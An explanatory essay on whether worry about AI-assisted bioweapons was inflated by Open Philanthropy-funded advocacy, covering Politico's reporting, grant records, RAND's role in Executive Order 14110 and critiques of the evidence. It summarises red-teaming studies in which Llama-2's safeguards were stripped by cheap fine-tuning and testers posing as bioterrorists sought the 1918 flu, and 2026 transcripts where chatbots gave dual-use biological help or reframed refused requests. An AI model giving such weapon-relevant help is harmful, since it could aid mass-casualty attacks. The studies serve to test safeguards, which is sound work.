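# Has concern about AI-enabled bioweapons been inflated by effective-altruist-funded advocacy?

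## What was reported about money and influence in Washington

The worry about AI and biological weapons concerns two kinds of software. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might coach someone through laboratory work they aren't trained to do. A biological design tool, an AI model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, might help a trained scientist design a more dangerous agent. Congressional hearings took up the worry in 2023, and President Biden addressed it in an executive order that October. Critics soon argued that it had received this attention because of money from the effective altruism movement.

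That movement is effective altruism (EA), whose members try to do the most good per dollar or hour. Many prioritise preventing global catastrophes. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funds work on AI risk and on biosecurity through separate programmes, which are easy to confuse when reading about its influence.

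"Inflated" can mean at least three things here, and people who use the word tend to switch between them. It can mean that funding gave the risk more attention than it would otherwise have had, which is the subject of almost all the reporting from Washington. Grant records and staff lists are relevant evidence, but nobody can know how much attention the risk would have received in 2023 without the grants. "Inflated" can also mean that advocates claimed more than their studies showed, which readers can check only by comparing the claims with the studies. Or it can mean that the risk itself is small. The funding isn't evidence for or against that, because a donor can draw attention to a real danger and an unfunded expert can exaggerate.

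### The Politico series

Most of that reporting goes back to Brendan Bordelon of Politico, who published four articles between October 2023 and February 2024.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people in technology policy and places them in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. In the article of 13 October 2023, Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were three of the four senators leading the Senate's bipartisan work on AI, and Blumenthal had just co-written a proposal to license advanced models. Bordelon also traced Open Philanthropy grants to two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

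The placements were legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the paper that people whose funders have an interest in AI policy should not help write it, calling this "a conflict of interest". Horizon replied, "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", and said that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that host offices decide what fellows work on. A source close to the institute said some fellows are sceptical of EA and have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

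Open Philanthropy defended itself by saying that Horizon is a separate body. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, retelling the Politico article, reports that Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity. Levine also denied that the funder had a say in screening or placing fellows. There was little separation for the first cohort. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists $2,869,940 in grants to fellows and some of their hosts for what it then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. One of the fifteen fellows listed went to Heinrich's office. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

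The programme included biology from the start, as the 2022 fellowship covered "AI or biosecurity policy". Four of the fifteen fellows went to hosts that work on health security or biological threats: two to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and one to the Department of Health and Human Services. One of the two at Johns Hopkins, Pannu, later testified to a House subcommittee as a member of the centre's staff (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Another Horizon fellow, at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, studied whether chip controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks.

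The dispute in October 2023, however, was over licensing, and neither side's argument depended on whether AI helps anyone make a weapon. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies" because only a few well-funded companies could cope with it, and that those companies were in Open Philanthropy's network. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the firms with vast resources and spare the start-ups.

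In mid-December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, especially its Section 4, as Senator Ted Cruz later summarised the article in a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions rather than helping the administration carry out its own priorities, a remark that Liberty Nation repeated. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also quotes RAND as saying that it exists to do research on "critical topics of the day" and to share it. The two sides agreed that RAND had contributed to the order but disagreed about how much.

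The article of 30 December 2023 focused most on biosecurity. The last, on 23 February 2024, covered registered lobbying on AI risk in general by groups that Politico called "AI doomsayers". It reported modest sums. Two groups had spent about $100,000 each in the last quarter of 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had spent $500,000 since 2020. The blogger technoskeptic, in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, made the fair complaint that Bordelon gave no figure for what technology companies spend on the other side. In 2023, 460 organisations lobbied on AI, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to figures from the watchdog OpenSecrets in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. But lobbying disclosures also leave out most of the EA money, which went into fellowships and think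 tanks.

### What the grants were for

Sources disagree on the size of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift to RAND. Politico reported $10 million, another listing gives $16.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's own figure in May 2024 was $14 million. A gift that grew in stages would explain the differences, but Open Philanthropy does not say that this happened. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money at his discretion, and he allocated it to policy and technical research on biosecurity and to training people for the field.

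The other gifts to RAND, for AI and emerging technology, were also at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million that October. In 2024 Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million for the technology training and research that the April gift had started. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million.

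CSET received far more. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes the $55 million launch grant and lists two later ones. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, gives a slightly different figure for the last of these grants and names two smaller funders.

| Recipient | Award date | Sum | Field |
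|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | AI and security |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | AI and security |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | AI and security |
| Technology Policy Fellowship | January 2022 | $2.9 million | AI or biosecurity |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Emerging technology |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | AI |
| RAND | By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
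| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | AI and emerging technology |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | AI |

These grants total about $143 million, and the one gift specifically for biosecurity is about a tenth of that. The table omits Open Philanthropy's grants to Johns Hopkins and other biosecurity institutions, so it doesn't show how much influence the funder has in that field. It does suggest that the network Bordelon described worked mainly on AI policy, with biology as one of its subjects.

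Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the CSET grant do not fit well with a campaign to frighten Washington. One risk it listed was that the new centre might "lead to premature regulatory attention" to AI, and it said that heavy government involvement could be harmful at that stage. But it also wanted policymakers to consider concerns about accidents and arms races, and it chose the centre's head partly for that reason.

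### RAND and Executive Order 14110

That head was Matheny. His official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) says he worked at Oxford University and the World Bank, then became director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He founded CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and took over RAND in July 2022. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it backed him because he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost. It said it would reconsider its support for CSET if he left.

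Matheny's concern about biology came before the gifts to RAND. In February 2023 he told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security, in a presentation that RAND published. In Senate testimony the next month, he included the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats from AI (Matheny, 2023). The first of the 2023 gifts arrived in April. This timing counts against the crude version of the charge, in which a donor pays a think tank to adopt a view. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which Open Philanthropy looked for a person who already held the view and then inflated the attention it received by giving him the means to hire others and be heard.

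Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny in September 2023 as one of five initial trustees of a body that would eventually elect most of the AI company's board. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the trustees as financially disinterested, but Matheny held this role while his staff at RAND were helping the White House write rules for AI developers. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

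On 19 September 2023, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's technology and security policy centre, testified to a Senate subcommittee. His written statement appears in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology*, lists three witnesses. Two of them, Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, came from organisations with large Open Philanthropy grants. Cruz later wrote that the executive order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. If so, at least part of RAND's influence went through a public hearing, where anyone could read the proposals and object. But outsiders could not see the written drafts at the time. Matheny told RAND staff that October that the organisation's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

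Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also directed the White House science office to write a framework under which companies that make DNA to order would screen customers and sequences, and it made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that complied. The concern about biology came closest to having legal force in these clauses. They are in Section 4, where Politico reported that RAND was most heavily involved. But Section 4 also covers cybersecurity, the labelling of AI-generated content and much else, so RAND's involvement in it does not establish who wanted the biology clauses, or whether the White House would have written them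 anyway.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By May 2026 his administration was close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies it had rejected, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026). That reversal concerned AI oversight in general, but it suggests that support for such rules did not depend on who had staffed the Biden White House.

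### The Cruz letter and the Washington Examiner documents

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He asked RAND to explain its part in drafting the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and list its federal funding for work on AI or misinformation. The letter does not mention biology, though readers sometimes take it for an attack on the bioweapons concern. Cruz's concern was censorship. He argued that the order would let the government control speech through AI, and that RAND had already helped it do so on social media.

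Some of his details were wrong or out of date. He described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny stepped down, and he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. His figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND matches the total of the April and October grants but omits the biosecurity gift, which was the most relevant to an argument about biology.

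On 17 April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described more documents, released after a freedom-of-information request. While at the White House, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, and Buchanan went on to help design the limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic, in whose first funding round Moskovitz had been a major investor, later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so a donor was not paying for a White House adviser. Buchanan replied that he had carefully followed the law and government ethics requirements, and that he took direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. The newspaper cautioned that ties to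 CSET do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Nothing in the documents as reported concerns biological weapons.

The articles, grant records and letters are strong evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees had access to Congress and the White House, and that RAND helped draft a major order. One can only infer how much less attention biological risk would have received without them. The reporting hardly addresses whether the concern is false, and complaints about the quality of the underlying research need to be examined separately.

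### The argument among effective altruists

The October article divided effective altruists. Many thought Bordelon had unfairly held EA's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. In their view, he had let critics dismiss long-term AI risk as science fiction when a few minutes of searching would have turned up years of detailed argument about how likely the risk is and how anyone could know.

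Others thought the conflict-of-interest complaint was reasonable, regardless of Politico's tone. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. People who trusted the individuals involved could believe that these ties didn't affect the fellowships, but they couldn't expect strangers to share that trust. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth a reported $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. One participant guessed that Horizon was not unusual among the companies and foundations that court Congress, but admitted that nobody had tested this.

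Some effective altruists also had a complaint that had little to do with Politico. Effective altruists ask a charity that hands out malaria nets for trial data and a cost per life saved, but these critics could find nothing comparable to support the money going into AI safety. One wrote, in effect, that they had arguments where they would normally demand evidence.

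## The case that the danger was exaggerated

Critics found their best argument when they applied that demand for evidence to biology. Policy papers from 2023 that proposed limits on AI cited weak experiments with chatbots and bioweapons. People with quite different aims then made the same criticism. Investors and developers who favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, wanted less regulation, while researchers who study AI's social harms wanted more, aimed at problems such as biased facial recognition. A reader can agree with the criticism of the evidence and still reject both groups' policies.

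### Two studies without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in an MIT class called Safeguarding the Future. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer, conceived the study. Students and instructors without graduate-level science training formed three groups of three or four. Each group used one computer to ask GPT-4, Bing, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols and suggested ways to get materials or hire out the work. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the data came from the groups' own reports at the end of the class.

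Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". But in their methods section, they called the study "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to start one.

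The study had no control group of students working without the AI model, so it could not measure the model's effect. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, and they had already heard experts talk about biological risk. A group with only a search engine might have produced the same list or a much shorter one.

Four months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), again with Esvelt, reported a second exercise in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta: the ordinary version and one whose safeguards had been removed through further training. They were told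 to pose as bioterrorists, state their intentions openly, and find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus partly because existing immunity would probably stop it from spreading.

The ordinary version of the model almost always refused to help. The altered version nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful. None obtained everything they needed, though one came very close. Participants lost considerable time to facts and references the model had invented. Where they got stuck, the researchers, who already knew the answer, asked the altered model the right question and found that it could respond correctly.

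The study, which Open Philanthropy funded, was a reasonable test of whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights, and it found that they don't. Removing them had cost about $200, against several million dollars to train the original model. But both groups had a chatbot and everyone could search the web, so the study can't show whether the chatbot added anything to the web. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They said they were claiming only that LLMs make the information easier to digest, not that it was unavailable elsewhere, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They accepted that current models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." They wanted developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, to be liable for catastrophes above a set threshold and to carry insurance,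 much as the owners of nuclear plants do.

### Where the footnotes led

In late 2023 a pseudonymous essayist, writing for an online community that takes AI risk very seriously, checked every biology citation in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The essayist required evidence to show both that a chatbot offers information people can't easily get from a textbook or a search engine, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon, as opposed to getting equipment or doing the long work of development.

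By that standard, none of the citations was good evidence. Some concerned AI's general usefulness in chemistry. One was an overview whose author called the risks largely speculative. Anthropic's material came closest, because the company had said that an unprotected model could help a bad actor more than the internet alone could, but it had published none of the underlying data. The MIT class was the only experiment on bioweapons cited.

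The essayist then looked at the funding. Open Philanthropy had funded the Centre and given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit where two of the class study's authors worked. The study's acknowledgements name no funder, so the link in that case is through their employer. The essayist saw two possible explanations. Perhaps the funder sincerely wanted to know the answer and unluckily financed experiments that couldn't provide it. Or perhaps it got what it wanted, science just good enough for a footnote in papers that already favoured restricting open models. The truth might also be somewhere in between.

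The second explanation is hard to reconcile with some of Open Philanthropy's other grants. Open Philanthropy also funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the essayist relied on a researcher there to show that knowledge may not be the main obstacle. An employee of another grantee said that, apart from one project, they knew of no case in a year and a half in which the funder had asked for work on a particular topic. This is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy commissioned propaganda, but it may still have chosen people who were already worried, as it did with Matheny, and not pressed them for control groups.

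Defenders also pointed out that the policy paper explicitly declined to claim that existing models were already too risky. The essayist admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but replied that such papers tend to pair factual claims about models of the indefinite future with policy demands for now or soon.

One of Gopal's co-authors conceded that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author agreed that without it, the paper did not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts, but said the main point was about future models, which would make fewer mistakes and serve as cheap expert tutors. The co-author asked whether the doubters would bet that LLMs would have almost no effect on drug research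 over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

The question about future models is a good one, and pointing out flaws in a study of Llama-2 doesn't answer it. But the argument about future models didn't need the study either. The co-author defended running it partly by saying that policy audiences would have found the point less clear without a demonstration. The charge of exaggeration is justified here, because the demonstration was meant to illustrate a forecast but reached policymakers in a form that looked like a measurement.

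Some defenders added that biosecurity researchers withhold their most alarming evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. The essayist answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence should be even more careful with the evidence they do publish.

Outsiders reached similar conclusions. In November 2023, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* found not enough evidence that LLMs raise the risk, especially compared with a search engine. A year later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the popular concerns lacked scientific support. It criticized the MIT class for having no baseline, and called for research on the whole chain from a bad intention to the release of a working agent. Four of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral,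 which both release open-weight models, so effective altruists aren't the only interested party in this literature. The review's conclusion also applied only to the models of 2024 and left open what later ones might do.

### The 2026 transcripts

Esvelt kept questioning chatbots, and The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) later brought his transcripts to a far larger audience. He and other experts had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations. In one, Google's Gemini ranked threats to the cattle industry by the economic damage they might do. In another, ChatGPT declined to model how biological material would disperse but then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. A Google model gave a scientist in the Midwest 8,000 words on making a virus. He said the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with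 bad intentions.

The New York Times reported no comparison between these transcripts and a web search, which the MIT studies also lacked, and Google said its biologists had found only public, harmless information in Esvelt's Gemini chats. Unlike the students in the class, the people asking were experts, who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so their results are weak evidence of how a novice would fare. The experts also chose which conversations to share, partly in the hope that publicity would push companies to tighten their safeguards.

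A search engine isn't always the right comparison, though. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", which search engines rarely do. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. One, the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people may struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. Testing that would require comparing experts who have a chatbot with experts who don't. The transcripts are decent evidence that safeguards let dangerous information through, but they are a poor measure of how much more dangerous that information makes anyone.

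Anthropic, which critics accuse of exaggerating the danger, played it down when the transcripts came from Claude. Its safety leader Alexandra Sanderford said that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need in order to act. Scientists remain divided, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (September 2026, in Japanese) notes that quite a few consider current safeguards sufficient.

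### Open models and the companies that compete with them

A company can watch for misuse and cut users off only if it keeps its model's weights private. If the biological risk is large, the natural remedy burdens open developers but not their closed competitors. Open-weight advocates suspect this is part of the risk's appeal. The newsletter essay *AI Biorisk* complained that the Centre for the Governance of AI had used bioweapons, among other threats, to argue that open-source AI in particular carried "extreme risks".

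Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has made the case for open models most persistently. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a stake in the rules. In a statement to the Senate, he argued that restrictions on open-source AI would shut out academics, who often can't afford to build large models themselves. In *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), he asked for policy based on evidence rather than "existential angst".

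On its website, a16z describes an ecosystem of advocacy groups with money from "large philanthropic networks and legacy corporations", and adds, "Their primary tool? Fear." The firm compares these groups to the Baptists and bootleggers of the Prohibition era, when believers in temperance gave moral cover to people who profited from the ban on alcohol. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed how the debate "got captured by doomerism" and why open source was "wrongly equated to nuclear risk". Gopal and colleagues had compared open models to nuclear reactors. The investors' more technical point is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. On this point they agree with the essayist and with Peppin and colleagues.

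By 2025 the White House was making a broader version of the charge. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that suited it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His colleague Sriram Krishnan argued that the EA and AI safety lobby was angry over lost influence (Fortune, 2025).

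That November, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA donors. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks drew on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the donors' grantees and on polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The poll can't show that donors caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the donors' main concerns. The quoted remarks by Sacks and Krishnan also don't mention biological weapons, so they are evidence of hostility to the movement but not of whether a chatbot helps anyone make such a weapon.

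The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, gave some support to the charge that this advocacy protects incumbents in Politico's article of 30 December 2023, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He said many effective altruists believe that "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer", so they are in no hurry to reduce concentration in the industry. On this account, they sincerely accept less competition for the sake of safety, and the incumbents still benefit.

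By the summer of 2026, the theory that big companies use catastrophic risk to shut out open models no longer fit most of them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from that August, describes an open letter in favour of open-weight AI with more than a hundred signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

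The essayist, a member of the AI safety community, says most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and he opposes spending political capital on an early ban on open models. He argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. He expects AI to double such people's effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack would come first and governments would react. He admits this reasoning could fail, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so quickly that a small attack may not come in time. Still, he defends open models without claiming that the danger is invented.

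### Present harms and the TESCREAL argument

Deborah Raji, the AI researcher who had objected to licensing, was furious about one of the studies by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy. "All of this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online," she told Politico. She was largely right that the information was available online, and Gopal and colleagues had said much the same. But because the MIT studies had no control group, they can't show whether a chatbot beats a search engine. Raji's further claim that there was "nothing exceptional" about getting the information from an LLM was therefore as untested as the studies' own claims.

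Raji worries more that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico he wondered why tech-funded groups weren't also pressing him to regulate biased facial recognition. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to EA, answered that Washington can deal with both, but he also called the questions about facial recognition a "major distraction", which somewhat supports Raji's concern.

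Something similar may have happened within biosecurity. Nancy Connell, a Rutgers University researcher, said that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors repeatedly pressed staff to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", explicitly to secure Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" the first such grant, in 2016, and that it had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology. Her account is unusually direct testimony that the money changed what biosecurity researchers worked on, but it concerns catastrophes in general, not AI. Two other biosecurity researchers told Politico that they saw little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise the risk. They stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation from EA-linked groups that fund their organisations. If many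 of their colleagues share these doubts and the fear of voicing them, experts sound more alarmed in public than they are in private, but two people are too few to establish that.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that data on catastrophes are bound to be scarce because they haven't happened. He said people had also called his organisation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID-19.

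The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist, criticize the beliefs behind the funding. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes of transcending human limits through technology, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who don't exist yet. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in membership, descend partly from eugenics, and lead some followers to race to build superhuman AI and others to warn that it will kill everyone. They say both responses draw attention away from the people AI harms today.

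Whether an LLM helps someone make a virus doesn't depend on the ideology of the people studying it. A longtermist and a critic of longtermism who run the same controlled trial should get the same result. Ideology does affect how much attention people think a given probability deserves, because somebody who counts trillions of future lives will worry about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction that others would ignore. Yet an attack that killed millions would be terrible by almost any moral view, so people can be concerned about bioweapons without counting future lives. Gebru and Torres's argument has more force when researchers keep their evidence secret, because outsiders then have only the researchers' judgement to go on, and it is fair to ask what shaped it.

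### California's SB 1047

These complaints came together in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Fortune (2024), it would have required developers of very large models to test them for safety and take steps to limit catastrophic risks. The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from biological weapons, but also mass casualties from chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and major cyberattacks on infrastructure.

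One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received at least $4 million from Open Philanthropy. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. Opponents attributed the bill's focus on catastrophe to effective altruism. Casado was among the bill's most forceful critics. Wiener replied that the bill asked large AI companies only to do the safety testing they had already promised. His reply doesn't settle where the focus on catastrophe came from, but it makes that focus harder to dismiss as one movement's obsession.

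Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could miss smaller specialised ones that were just as dangerous. He also wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis, a request similar to that of the MIT studies' critics. But he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

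## The case that the concern does not depend on the funding

Defenders of the concern about AI point out that specialists were preparing for deliberate epidemics well before the term "effective altruism" existed. They add that government departments, scientific academies and a White House openly hostile to EA have since taken the danger seriously. But the history is better evidence about biological weapons than about AI. By the time chatbots could discuss virology, Open Philanthropy had been funding leading biosecurity institutions for about six years, and nobody can observe what those institutions would have concluded about AI without that funding.

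### Biosecurity institutions before and after the grants

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security opened in 1998, almost two decades before its first Open Philanthropy grant. In 2005 it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state facing a smallpox attack by terrorists. The center studied such attacks without assuming they were likely, and experts in one of its 2015 studies disagreed considerably about the probability.

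In October 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the centre $2.7 million for a programme that trains future leaders in biosecurity. In January 2017 it gave $16 million over three years, enough to raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2017). Spread evenly, that grant would have supplied about two-thirds of the new budget. Open Philanthropy added $20.2 million over three years in 2019 and $10 million over three years in 2023. Depending so heavily on one donor makes it hard for the centre to ignore what that donor wants.

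Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2017 grant partly supports both Nancy Connell's complaint about pressure from her superiors at the centre and the centre's reply that its work on large-scale threats predated the funding. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than the funder did, but called the centre "open to receiving ongoing input from us". The centre planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on such risks. So it had worked on mass-casualty attacks for years, as it said, but it also agreed to do more of the work its funder cared about most. This makes Connell's account easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that anyone pressured staff.

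The money may also have given the centre more freedom. Open Philanthropy thought government contracts had limited the centre's independence, and hoped the grant would let it make more candid recommendations.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, also worked on biological threats before Open Philanthropy existed. An announcement on Longterm Wiki records $6 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, partly for new projects on global catastrophic biological risks. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) records another $3.5 million for general support. Open Philanthropy entered an established field and funded more of the work it considered scarce. Defenders can fairly say that the field's expertise predates this funding, though critics can fairly respond that the emphasis on catastrophic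 risks was new.

It is harder to judge whether the field's public views are sincere. The two sceptics who spoke to Politico insisted on anonymity, and VentureBeat repeated an anonymous biosecurity researcher's description of EA-linked funders as "an epic infiltration". But some people at funded institutions voice doubts under their own names. Steph Batalis works at CSET, one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, she pointed out that having the skills to make a biological weapon doesn't mean wanting to use one. The United States produces nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year, and attacks remain extremely rare. She also argued that closing basic gaps in biodefence would do more good than measures aimed at AI. Her candour is reassuring about CSET, but a researcher at a smaller institute with one donor may find it harder to voice doubts.

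### Government and academic assessments

The Department of Homeland Security gave the White House a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction in April 2024 and published it in June. It warned of "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's office for countering such weapons, told GZERO Media in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers for "all actors, including malign actors".

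Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that Biden's executive order, which RAND had helped to draft, assigned the subject to Callahan's office. Private AI labs and outside model evaluators contributed, alongside government experts and academics, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). The department's weapons specialists were free to answer that the risk was negligible and did not, but some of their information came from companies with a stake in the answer.

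The same order led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study of biological design tools. Its funding was more clearly separate, because the money came from the National Academies themselves and the Defense Department. Both sides can cite its findings. The committee found that existing tools could design toxins, but expected any harm to stay local. The tools could model only narrow features relevant to making an existing pathogen more virulent, partly because the necessary data were lacking. No available tool could design a virus from scratch. Somebody would also have to make the agent physically, and the software did not necessarily make that easier. The committee complained of "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks.

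In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, the technology's first organism not seen in nature, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The work concerned viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The result makes the Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus out of date, but it does not show that a tool can predict how a new pathogen would spread among humans or how ill it would make them. It also does not remove the difficulty of production, since trained scientists did the laboratory work.

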